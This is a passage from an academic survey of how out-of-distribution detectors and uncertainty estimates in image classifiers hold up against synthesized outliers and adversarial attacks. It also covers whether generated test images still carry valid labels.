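The algorithm estimates this regret from how quickly the loss changes when all the logits grow by the same factor. For a single outlier, the estimate is 0 for an even prediction, 0.77 for (0.9, 0.1) and 5.1 for (0.99, 0.01), while the divergences are 0, 0.51 and 1.61. The adversary therefore concentrates more heavily on the most confident mistakes.

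With TinyImageNet as the source of real outliers, the share of test outliers that the classifier accepted fell from 45.7% with ordinary outlier exposure to 25.4% for CIFAR-100, and from 12.4% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, with real outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K-P collection, it fell from 73.8% to 59.8%. On CIFAR-100, random weight changes accounted for about two thirds of the reduction, lowering the rate to 32.5%, and the adversary's search accounted for the other 7 points. Adversarial changes to the pixels barely lowered the rate, from 45.7% to 45.2%.

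The disadvantage for testing is that the method never produces a picture. Wang and colleagues assume that the transformed outliers still belong to none of the known classes, but nobody can check this by looking at them.

### Synthesis without an adversary

Most recent progress comes from methods that choose outliers by rule instead of training a network to oppose the classifier. Early versions work with the features a network extracts from images. VOS samples points that are unlikely under the distribution of each class's features, and NPOS looks for points far from their nearest neighbours.

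Newer versions use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *Dream the impossible* introduced Dream-OOD. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), Dream-OOD alters text embeddings, the lists of numbers that guide what a diffusion model draws. The resulting images lie near the edges of the known classes. *GOOD* (2025) steers a diffusion model's sampling without training the model further. BOOD selects outliers using the classifier's decision boundary, which makes it closer to an adversarial method than the others.

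Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, use a score from optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. Their method, SBOG, first trains an encoder that places images of a class near a fixed point for that class. It then scores any latent point z by how poorly the n training points zᵢ support it:

$$E(z)=-\varepsilon\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}\Big)$$

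where d is a distance and ε sets how quickly support fades with distance. With ε = 1 and two training points at distances 1 and 3, the score is 1.57. If z moves until the distances are 4 and 6, the score rises to 4.57.

Each training point has a score for how unusual it is. The program picks one of the points with the highest scores and adds random noise to it to make many candidates. It discards candidates whose score is too low or whose direction differs too much from that of the class, then keeps the one with the highest score. The limit on direction stops candidates from drifting into another class or becoming meaningless. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then turns the chosen point into a picture.

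The table gives Sun and Liu's figures for the share of test outliers that detectors accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images. Lower is better. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| VOS | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 46.7% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 10.7% |
| *GOOD* | 17.7% | 25.7% |
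| SBOG | 15.3% | 12.4% |

SBOG is the best overall on these figures, leading on ImageNet-100 but slightly behind BOOD on CIFAR-100. BOOD and *GOOD* had no public code, so their figures come from earlier papers instead of new runs. Scenes remain a weakness that the averages don't show. SBOG's CIFAR-100 detector accepted about 5% of house numbers but 47% of the scenes in the Places365 collection, and BOOD's accepted 41% of those scenes.

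Sun and Liu also tried training the encoder with a worst-case objective, so that an image would still match its class under small changes. This lowered the rate on ImageNet-100 from 15.3% to 14.8% but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 12.4% to 13.0%.

The large gap between GANs and diffusion methods doesn't prove adversarial training is a bad way to find outliers, because Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous collection of web images, while a GAN in the style of Lee and colleagues learns only from the classifier's training set. The method of Wang and colleagues shows that an adversary can still help when it has varied real outliers. Its 25.4% on CIFAR-100 is much worse than SBOG's 12.4%, but the classifiers differ and only four of the five outlier collections are the same.

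SBOG's class condition also makes it less clear what the detector should learn. Among the 250 top-ranked candidates, the condition raised the share that belonged to the intended class from 38% to 82%. A picture that belongs to the class "goldfish" but lies at its edge may be an unusual goldfish, which a classifier should recognise and not reject. The benchmarks can't show whether a detector wrongly rejects such pictures, because their outliers come from other classes. They also contain no outliers deliberately altered to get past the detector.

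## Do uncertainty scores hold up on inputs searched out to defeat them?

By 2022, at least seven published detectors were almost perfect at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers, so that benchmark could no longer rank them. A benchmark also contains only the outliers that someone collected, and a detector that rejects all of them may still accept a slightly different picture. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduces Evaluation-via-Generation, a method that searches for such pictures among the outputs of a generator without training the generator against the detector.

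### Searching a fixed generator

The search needs a space of variations, which is the set of pictures a generator g can make from a short list of numbers z. Yoon and colleagues used three generators. The affine generator uses five numbers to rotate, shift, enlarge and shear a real house-number picture. The colour generator uses four to change the picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. StyleGAN2, a GAN the researchers trained on the house-number pictures, turns 64 numbers into a new picture. It is trained only against its own discriminator, so the same generator can be used to test every detector.

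The detector gives each picture a score f, which is higher for more unusual pictures, and the search looks for the z with the lowest score. The score usually has many separate low points, and a program that only moves downhill can get stuck in a shallow one. Yoon and colleagues therefore define a probability distribution that favours low scores and draw samples from it:

$$p(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\big(-f(g(z))/T\big)$$

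Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the temperature T sets how strongly the distribution favours low scores. The researchers rescale f so that the scores of normal images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they set T to 1. Lowering an image's score by 1 then makes it about 2.7 times as likely.

To sample from this distribution, the program starts at a random z and proposes a small random step. It takes the step if the new picture has a lower score, and otherwise takes it with probability exp(−increase/T), which is 37% for an increase of 1 and 5% for an increase of 3. These uphill steps let it escape shallow low points. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the lowest-scoring picture it found. The researchers ran 5,000 such searches per detector and computed the AUROC between the resulting pictures and 10,000 normal photographs.

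The search uses only the detector's scores, so it also works when its gradients are unavailable. A trained generator would be faster to use, but training it against the detector would risk mode collapse.

### Near-perfect detectors under the search

The table shows the AUROC for several detectors with house numbers as the outliers. CSI measures distances between features that a network learned without labels. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from the average features of each class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. The last three detectors were trained on deliberately altered outliers, as explained below. The column for pixel changes shows the AUROC under an ordinary attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.01.

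| Detector | Real test images | Pixel changes | Affine | Colour | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |

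Detectors that scored equally well on the benchmark performed very differently on the generated inputs. The Mahalanobis detector did badly even though its weights had been tuned on 1,000 house-number images from SVHN. CSI did best on house numbers, probably because its training already included changes similar to the affine and colour changes. Its advantage didn't extend to faces, where its AUROC fell from 0.890 on real photographs to 0.484 on generated ones.

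These figures describe the worst pictures that a long search could find, so they are not failure rates. If a detector wrongly accepts one generated picture in 1,000, then 2,000 independent draws would include at least one such picture 86% of the time, and a search that favours low scores should find one even more often. Outlier Exposure's fall from 0.997 to 0.620 shows that pictures that fool it are easy to find by searching, but not that they are common.

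The AUROC on real images can also hide how many normal images a detector must reject in practice to catch every outlier. Yoon and colleagues took the single outlier with the lowest score and counted how many of the 10,000 normal photographs scored even lower. For CSI, the count was 8,208 with real house numbers and 6,866 with generated ones. A threshold strict enough to reject every house number would therefore also reject 18% of normal photographs with the real house numbers and 31% with the generated ones. For Outlier Exposure, the shares were 44% and 82%, even though its AUROC on the real house numbers was 0.997.

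Some of the failures were on images that looked like random noise rather than house numbers. StyleGAN2 made realistic pictures under ordinary sampling, but the search sometimes reached parts of its input space that produced this noise. Yoon and colleagues could not prevent this and kept the noise in the results, reasoning that it was clearly not a CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector should reject noise, so these are real failures, but they weaken the claim that the test uses plausible outliers. The AUROC figures don't separate them from failures on realistic images.

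The failures have recognisable patterns. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan pictures, and ACET accepted generated faces with a certain expression. The pictures that fooled one detector most badly often fooled others of similar design. But Outlier Exposure and CSI, which work very differently, each rejected the pictures that fooled the other. This suggests that a system could use two dissimilar detectors and reject any picture that either rejects, though a search against the pair might find pictures that fool both.

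### A single test set for every detector

Evaluation-via-Generation makes different pictures for each detector. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make one set of difficult outliers and give it to every detector. They train a GAN on the detector's own training data, with two extra terms in the generator's loss:

$$L_G=L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda_p\,d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,G(z))-\lambda_s\,I(G(z))$$

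L_GAN is the ordinary loss of a GAN's generator. The LPIPS distance keeps the output visually close to a training image x. I is the epistemic uncertainty of a group of separately trained classifiers, computed by subtracting entropies as explained earlier. Because of the minus sign, the generator is trained to make the classifiers disagree. The researchers then keep only images with moderate disagreement, from 0.4 to 0.8 for ImageNet. The results look like patches of familiar objects in the wrong arrangement.

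These images were harder for most detectors than the usual test sets. The best detector, a group of large vision transformers, had an AUROC of 0.958 on ImageNet-O, a standard set of difficult outliers, and 0.886 on the generated images. Mukhoti and colleagues state that the generated images were harder than every standard set except Species, but in five of the twelve rows for convolutional networks in their table, the generated images were slightly easier than ImageNet-O. For example, a ResNet-50 with softmax confidence scored 0.534 on the generated images and 0.528 on ImageNet-O.

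Mukhoti and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that detectors rank broadly the same on generated and real outliers, so an engineer may not need any real outliers to compare them. The figures support this for large differences. Transformers beat convolutional networks on all the sets, and groups of models beat single ones. The ranking is less reliable when detectors perform similarly. A medium-sized transformer with an energy score (computed from all the logits) beat a large one with softmax confidence by 0.832 to 0.801 on the generated images, but lost by 0.856 to 0.869 on ImageNet-O. They acknowledge that the claim also assumes standard test sets represent the outliers a system will meet in use.

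The loss limits what this test can find. This generator, like that of Lee and colleagues, moves towards images on which some classifiers have low confidence. If every classifier in the group confidently gives an image the same wrong label, the disagreement is close to zero and the image never enters the test set. A test set shared by all the detectors also can't target a weakness specific to one of them, such as the Mahalanobis detector's acceptance of pink pictures.

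Mukhoti and colleagues also trained a generator with the opposite aims, to change an image's appearance while keeping the classifiers in agreement. They measured the effect with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For one transformer, the error was 3.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 18.6% on the worst common corruption and 26.2% on the generated images. The models were confident and wrong if the altered images still belonged to their original classes. Mukhoti and colleagues checked this with other classifiers, which is weaker evidence than asking people.

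### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attack can also make a classifier's confidence useless without changing any of its answers. Suppose a traffic-sign system sends a person every prediction made with less than 80% confidence. It correctly labels one sign with 95% confidence and mislabels another with 50%. An attacker alters the images slightly so that the confidences become 60% and 90%. The labels and accuracy stay the same, but the system now sends the correct prediction to a person and acts on the wrong one.

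Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced this attack. For an image x with predicted class ŷ, it solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \gamma\,p_{\hat y}(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_{\hat y}(x+\delta)\ge p_c(x+\delta)\ \text{ for every class } c$$

where γ is 1 if the prediction is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The attack therefore lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, and the constraint keeps the predicted class on top. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on classifiers trained on ImageNet. Very small perturbations made the classifiers more confident when wrong than when right. The attack worked on softmax confidence, on averages over several networks, on dropout and on SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to abstain. Averaging several models, the standard way to measure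 epistemic uncertainty, is therefore no defence in itself.

To choose γ, the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. Attacks that need no labels simply push the uncertainty of every image up or down. Raising it could overwhelm the people who check doubtful cases, while lowering it lets doubtful cases through. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, use both directions to measure how much room an attacker has. Their uncertainty span is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attack can reach:

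$$\text{span}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}H\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}H\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attack could move the entropy of a classifier's prediction on an image. If an attack can push the entropy as low as 0.2 or as high as 1.1, the span is 0.9. They tested 23 classifiers that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples to make their predicted labels robust. With an attack budget of 8/255, the average span of the CIFAR-10 classifiers ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, where the largest possible entropy is 2.3. One classifier averaged only 0.15, but the researchers marked that result as unreliable because the classifier's design is known to hide gradients from attacks.

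A small span isn't necessarily good, since a useless classifier that gave every image the same probabilities would have a span of zero. The classifier with the span of 0.34 is somewhat like this, because its average confidence on unaltered images was 39 percentage points below its accuracy.

Ledda and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why adversarial training makes classifiers underconfident. Take two classes, and let z be the true probability of the first. Ordinary training does best by outputting z. If an attacker can shift the output by β towards either wrong answer, the best output becomes

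$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best output is 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. An attacker then has to shift the output further to make the classifier look certain. But the classifier also becomes less certain about normal images, which makes them harder to tell from outliers. The derivation covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an exact equilibrium, so it explains a tendency but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

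Ledda and colleagues measured the effect on detection by using entropy as the uncertainty score for six of the CIFAR-10 classifiers and altering only the outliers. When the outliers were new classes that resemble the CIFAR-10 ones, the AUROC of five classifiers fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 at 8/255, and that of the sixth fell from 0.84 to 0.35. When the outliers were handwritten digits, the sixth classifier did by far the best, falling only from 0.94 to 0.91, while the others started at 0.60–0.78 and ended at 0.54–0.75.

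Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained classifiers need no special defence against attacks on uncertainty. They compare these classifiers with undefended ones, which a small perturbation can make more certain about an outlier than about any normal image. The adversarially trained classifiers do better, but uncertainty scores with an AUROC of 0.65 are a poor basis for deciding which inputs a system should refuse.

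### Training on altered outliers

Several methods try to make the detector itself robust by applying adversarial training to outliers. ALOE uses outlier exposure but perturbs every training image, whether normal or an outlier:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),U\big)\Big]$$

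Here P_out is the collection of outliers and L(·, U) is the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution U, which is smallest when all classes get equal probability. The attack searches for the change that most hurts classification if the image is normal, or the change that makes the classifier most confident if it is an outlier. For example, if a traffic-sign classifier gives a picture of a cat at most 20% probability of being any one sign, but a small change raises this to 95%, the classifier trains on the changed picture.

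ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training) and ATOM both perturb only the outliers. ATOM also selects its outliers from a large collection, choosing those that are hard for the current detector to reject. This selection serves a similar purpose to the generators in the previous section.

In Yoon and colleagues' results, training ACET and ATOM on altered pixels protected them against altered pixels but not against new images of house numbers generated from scratch. Under pixel changes of up to 0.01, ACET stayed at 0.905 and ATOM at 0.992, while Outlier Exposure fell to 0.566. Under the StyleGAN2 search, ATOM fell to 0.616, practically the same as Outlier Exposure, and ACET fell to 0.425.

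### A guaranteed limit on confidence

An attack that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. GOOD, the Guaranteed OOD Detector in the table (unrelated to the diffusion method of the same name), addresses this with interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network. If pixel a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every unit in every layer gives an upper limit on the softmax confidence that any attack within the budget can produce. Training lowers this limit on outliers.

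The limit can be much higher than any confidence an attack could reach, because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a network must be trained to keep the ranges narrow, which restricts what it can learn.

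This restriction may be part of why GOOD had one of the lowest AUROCs on unaltered house numbers, at 0.943. The attack within 0.01 still lowered this to 0.714. The guarantee allows this because it caps the confidence on each outlier but doesn't ensure that the cap is below the confidence on normal images. It also doesn't cover rotated or newly generated house numbers, on which GOOD did little better than guessing.

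### Attacking the detector instead of the classifier

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argue that earlier tests of robust detectors were too weak. Some used attack budgets as small as 1/255, some altered only the outliers, and others attacked the classifier's label instead of the detector's score. OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training with image denoising, had an AUROC of 0.813 under an attack on its labels, but 0.544 under an attack on its detection score with the same budget.

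Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested the earlier methods with a multi-step gradient attack on the detection score, using a budget of 8/255. The attack could make normal images look unusual, make outliers look normal, or do both. The table shows the results with CIFAR-10 as the training data, averaged over eight sets of outliers. OpenGAN uses a GAN's discriminator as its detector. HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy than the standard one, and it trains only on normal images. ATD is the researchers' own method.

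| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, working on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT, recalibrated logits | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
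| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When the attack altered both normal images and outliers, every earlier method did worse than guessing. This is a very demanding test. Suppose a normal image has an uncertainty score of 0.3, an outlier has a score of 0.8, and the attack can move any score by 0.3. Raising the normal image's score to 0.6 or lowering the outlier's to 0.5 still leaves the outlier with the higher score, but doing both reverses the order. An attacker who wants to get an outlier past a detector doesn't need to alter normal images, so the column for attacked outliers is closer to that threat. In that column, ALOE and HAT do slightly better than guessing.

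Seen this way, the results agree with those of Ledda and colleagues, who altered only the outliers. Both groups found that adversarial training keeps detection somewhat above chance at 8/255. Their conclusions differ mainly because one group compares robust classifiers with undefended ones, while the other compares them with what a detector should achieve.

ATOM's AUROC on attacked outliers was 0.992 in the paper by Yoon and colleagues and 0.447 in the one by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed changes about three times as large and used the detector's gradients, whereas Yoon and colleagues used only its scores. The two papers also tested different outliers. A claim that a detector is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the type of attack and how much the attack could change the inputs.

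### The Adversarially Trained Discriminator

ATD, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator, combines a generator with attacks on real images. It first passes images through a feature extractor h, which is a frozen HAT classifier without its last layer. A discriminator D then estimates the probability that a set of features comes from a normal image. The generator G produces features directly, which is easier than producing whole images. The objective is

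$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\log\min_{\delta}D(h(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}D(h(x+\delta))\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

with every δ inside the budget and α set to 0.5. Suppose D gives a normal image a probability of 0.9, but a small change lowers this to 0.6. The discriminator trains on the changed image, where it has more to gain. For real outliers, which are photographs of food, the attack instead raises D. The generator's features need no separate attack, according to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

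The comparison with OpenGAN suggests that training against a generator alone gives little protection. OpenGAN's discriminator was also trained against a generator, but its AUROC fell to 0.425 when the attack altered only the outliers. GAN training teaches a discriminator to reject the generator's outputs, and a perturbed photograph of a bird may look nothing like those outputs.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues changed parts of ATD to see which ones mattered:

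| Version of ATD | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| Ordinary feature extractor instead of HAT | 0.706 | 0.029 |
| No attacks while training the discriminator | 0.947 | 0.511 |
| No feature extractor, so G makes images | 0.923 | 0.560 |
| No feature extractor, with attacks on generated images too | 0.916 | 0.546 |

The robust feature extractor matters most. With it, even a discriminator trained without attacks reached 0.511, better than any earlier defence. Attacks during training added another 0.18. Attacking the generated images slightly lowered the result, perhaps because those images keep changing during training. All five versions include a generator, so the comparison doesn't show how much the generator contributes.

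ATD also withstood perturbations made for other detectors, with an AUROC of at least 0.865 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were altered. This check is useful because a defence that only hides its gradients often fails against attacks made for another model. But all of these tests use small pixel changes, the kind ATD trained on. Such changes barely affected ATOM in one test, yet it still failed on newly generated house numbers, so a search like that of Yoon and colleagues would better test how far ATD's robustness extends. ATD was also less robust on CIFAR-100, a harder task, with an AUROC of 0.553 when the attack altered both kinds of input.

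### What robustness costs on ordinary inputs

Robust training can make detection worse when nobody is attacking. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the best undefended detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on unaltered images, compared with 0.943 for ATD and 0.843 for ALOE, which are both robustly trained. The detectors use different networks, so the gap isn't due to robust training alone.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, provide a better controlled comparison. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their ImageNet training, and tested 21 detection scores on each with eight sets of unaltered outliers. One series of models had standard adversarial training with increasing limits on the change to each pixel value, including a control model with a limit of zero.

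| Training budget | Accuracy on ImageNet | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.89 |
| 1/255 | 72% | 0.86 |
| 2/255 | 69% | 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 64% | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 55% | 0.71 |

Accuracy and AUROC both fall steadily as the budget grows. A budget of 8/255 lowers accuracy by 21 points and AUROC by 0.18, so an engineer who expects many natural outliers and few attackers may be better off without the defence. Very small budgets barely lower either measure. With an ℓ₂ limit of 0.05, for example, accuracy was still about 76% and AUROC 0.89.

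Detection probably worsens partly because accuracy falls. Averaged over the 56 models, softmax confidence separated outliers from correctly classified normal images with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.68. If those two figures stayed fixed, a fall in accuracy from 76% to 55% would lower the overall AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80, because more normal images would be misclassified. Krumpl and colleagues add that adversarial training shrinks the gaps between logits, which removes some of the information that confidence scores rely on.

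Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection either. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy to 79% but lowered the AUROC to 0.80. AugMix, the random method that competed well with adversarial generators on common corruptions, improved on the control in both respects, with 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90. It offers no particular protection against a deliberate attack, but its results show that training a model to handle altered images doesn't have to harm detection.

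The choice of score matters almost as much as the training. The combination of model and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Scores such as SCALE, which reshapes the network's activations, were excellent on ordinary ResNet-50s, but their performance varied a lot with other training methods. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, was more consistent. It separated outliers from correctly classified and misclassified images equally well, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both, so its performance should drop less when robust training lowers accuracy. But Krumpl and colleagues tested only unaltered images, and a score that is stable across training methods could still be easy to defeat by searching for inputs that fool it.

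## Do generated inputs still have a right answer, and does the model give it?

Suppose a generator alters 100 photographs of signs that read 30, and a classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 40%. The classifier may be failing badly, or the generator may have changed many of the signs to read 80 or made them unreadable. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the test program scores every answer against the original photograph's label. Someone first has to check each altered image for validity (whether it is still recognisable as something the task covers) and label preservation (whether the original label is still correct).

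### Four kinds of generated image

| | Original label still correct | Original label no longer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A 30 sign under light snow: the model should answer 30 | A 30 that the generator has turned into an 80: the model should answer 80 |
| Not valid | A 30 sign in fog so thick that nobody can read it: the model should express doubt | Coloured noise, or a cat: the model should refuse to answer |

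A test that uses only the original labels scores three of these cases wrongly. It counts the correct answer "80" as an error, counts a confident guess of "30" in the fog as correct, and has no correct answer for the cat. The valid image with a changed label can still expose a real error, such as an answer of "50", but only after a person relabels it.

Images from the bottom right are still useful for testing an OOD detector, so Yoon and colleagues could keep the noise-like pictures their search produced.

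### Invalid tests can make a test suite look more thorough

Software engineers were among the first to measure how many generated tests are invalid. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. They trained a variational autoencoder on each classifier's training data, used it to estimate how probable each test image was, and counted images below a threshold as invalid. They chose the threshold that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing, or house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

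By this measure, 42% of the generated tests were invalid on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. The invalid tests also inflated neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level, which engineers use to judge how thorough a set of tests is. On a digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons (69.2%), and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 42 (80.8%). An ordinary program mostly handles invalid input in separate error-handling code, but a neural network has no such part, so a meaningless image can activate the same neurons as a real digit. An engineer who selects tests for high coverage may therefore favour invalid ones.

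Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's probability estimate to DeepXplore's objective. The search produced more than five times as many valid tests for the digit classifiers and 1.6 times as many for the house-number classifiers. But the same autoencoder was used to guide the search and to decide which tests were valid, and a different model might have classified them differently. When the researchers checked validity with another generative model, PixelCNN++, the share of DLFuzz's tests that counted as invalid on one digit classifier rose from under 1% to 100%.

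### Human judgements of the same images

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people whether generated inputs were valid, meaning that a person who knows the domain can confidently assign them one of the task's labels. Five generators each produced 100 misclassified versions of the digit 5 from MNIST and another 100 from the house numbers in SVHN. Four of them also produced 20 misclassified pictures of pizza for an ImageNet classifier. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers of a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as an outline and bends it. None of the five trains a network against the classifier.

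Two people recruited online labelled each image or marked it as outside the task, and the researchers dropped images on which the two disagreed about validity. Two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, also judged the images. DAIV is the autoencoder check of Dola and colleagues. SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder but sets its threshold from the training data alone. The table shows some of the results.

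| Generator and dataset | Valid, DAIV | Valid, SelfOracle | Valid, people | Label kept, if valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad, MNIST | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |

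A generated input can look valid but no longer match its original label. Scoring by the original label, 5, would count all 100 of Sinvad's apparent failures on house numbers as errors. The two people who judged these images agreed on the validity of 74 and rated 67 of those valid, but only about 6 still showed a 5.

DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, so it is surprising that half of its valid house numbers lost their label. SVHN photographs are small and often blurred, and people may have misread some of them. Asking people to label the unaltered photographs too would show how much of the loss comes from the generator.

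### Why a validator may reject the images a tester wants

Both validators are effectively OOD detectors, because they reject an image when their autoencoder rebuilds it poorly, which tends to happen with unfamiliar images. A snow-covered sign is a valid input, but a validator trained on fair-weather photographs may reject it because it is out of distribution. The better a generator is at producing unfamiliar conditions, the more of its useful output these validators will remove.

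This happened with the handwritten digits. Every MNIST training image has a plain black background, so faint background noise was enough to get an image rejected. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz images that people judged valid, although nearly all of the 99 still showed a 5. The house numbers generated by DeepJanus are a weaker example. They are black-and-white outlines that look nothing like photographs, and both validators rejected all 46 that people could recognise. But only about 4 of those 46 still showed a 5, so the validators discarded few useful tests.

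On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted everything. Riccio and Tonella explain that autoencoders trained on such varied photographs learn enough textures and edges to rebuild almost any picture. Some of Sinvad's images were incoherent patchworks of familiar textures. People agreed on the validity of only 10 of its 20 images, and judged that 4 of those 10 showed no real object.

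Over all the images, the validators matched human judgement 78% of the time. That may be good enough to decide which images people should check first, but automatically deleting rejected images would bias the test towards familiar inputs. Neither validator checks labels. The structural-similarity limit in AdversarialAugment can also miss a changed label, since two signs that differ only in one digit are structurally very similar.

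### How many apparent failures are real?

Better image generators help only partly. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models, using the same search method for all three. The search starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and makes random changes to the generative model's input. It keeps the versions with the smallest gap

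$$p_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{c\neq\text{expected}}p_c(x)$$

and combines and alters them again, for up to 250 rounds. It stops when the gap becomes negative, which means the classifier has changed its answer. A total of 364 people then judged the images, two for each image.

Adding up the results for all generators and search settings gives the following totals:

| Task | Misclassified | Judged valid | Valid with label kept |
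|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 338 | 203 | 103 (30%) |
| House numbers | 379 | 132 | 54 (14%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 351 | 173 | 84 (24%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 371 | 320 | 149 (40%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 380 | 349 | 244 (64%) |
| All | 1,819 | 1,177 | 634 (35%) |

People confirmed only about one in three apparent failures. The true share could be somewhat higher, because an image counts as unconfirmed here if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid.

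The best type of generator depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, people confirmed 66 of 165 failures from the diffusion model but only 9 of 115 from the GAN. On handwritten digits, they confirmed 47 of 104 from the GAN and 18 of 131 from the diffusion model. The diffusion model had been trained on colour images, which may have made it worse at generating greyscale digits.

This kind of search tends to find changed labels because it stops as soon as the classifier changes its answer, and an accurate classifier should do that at about the point where the correct label changes. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 100 now show a different class, and the classifier labels all 100 correctly. A weak classifier that gets 180 of the other 900 wrong has 280 apparent failures, 64% of them real. A strong classifier that gets only 9 wrong has 109 apparent failures, 8% of them real. Human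 checking therefore becomes more important as classifiers improve. An earlier study by Riccio and Tonella found that failures generated for a high-quality model were also more likely to be invalid than those for a poor one.

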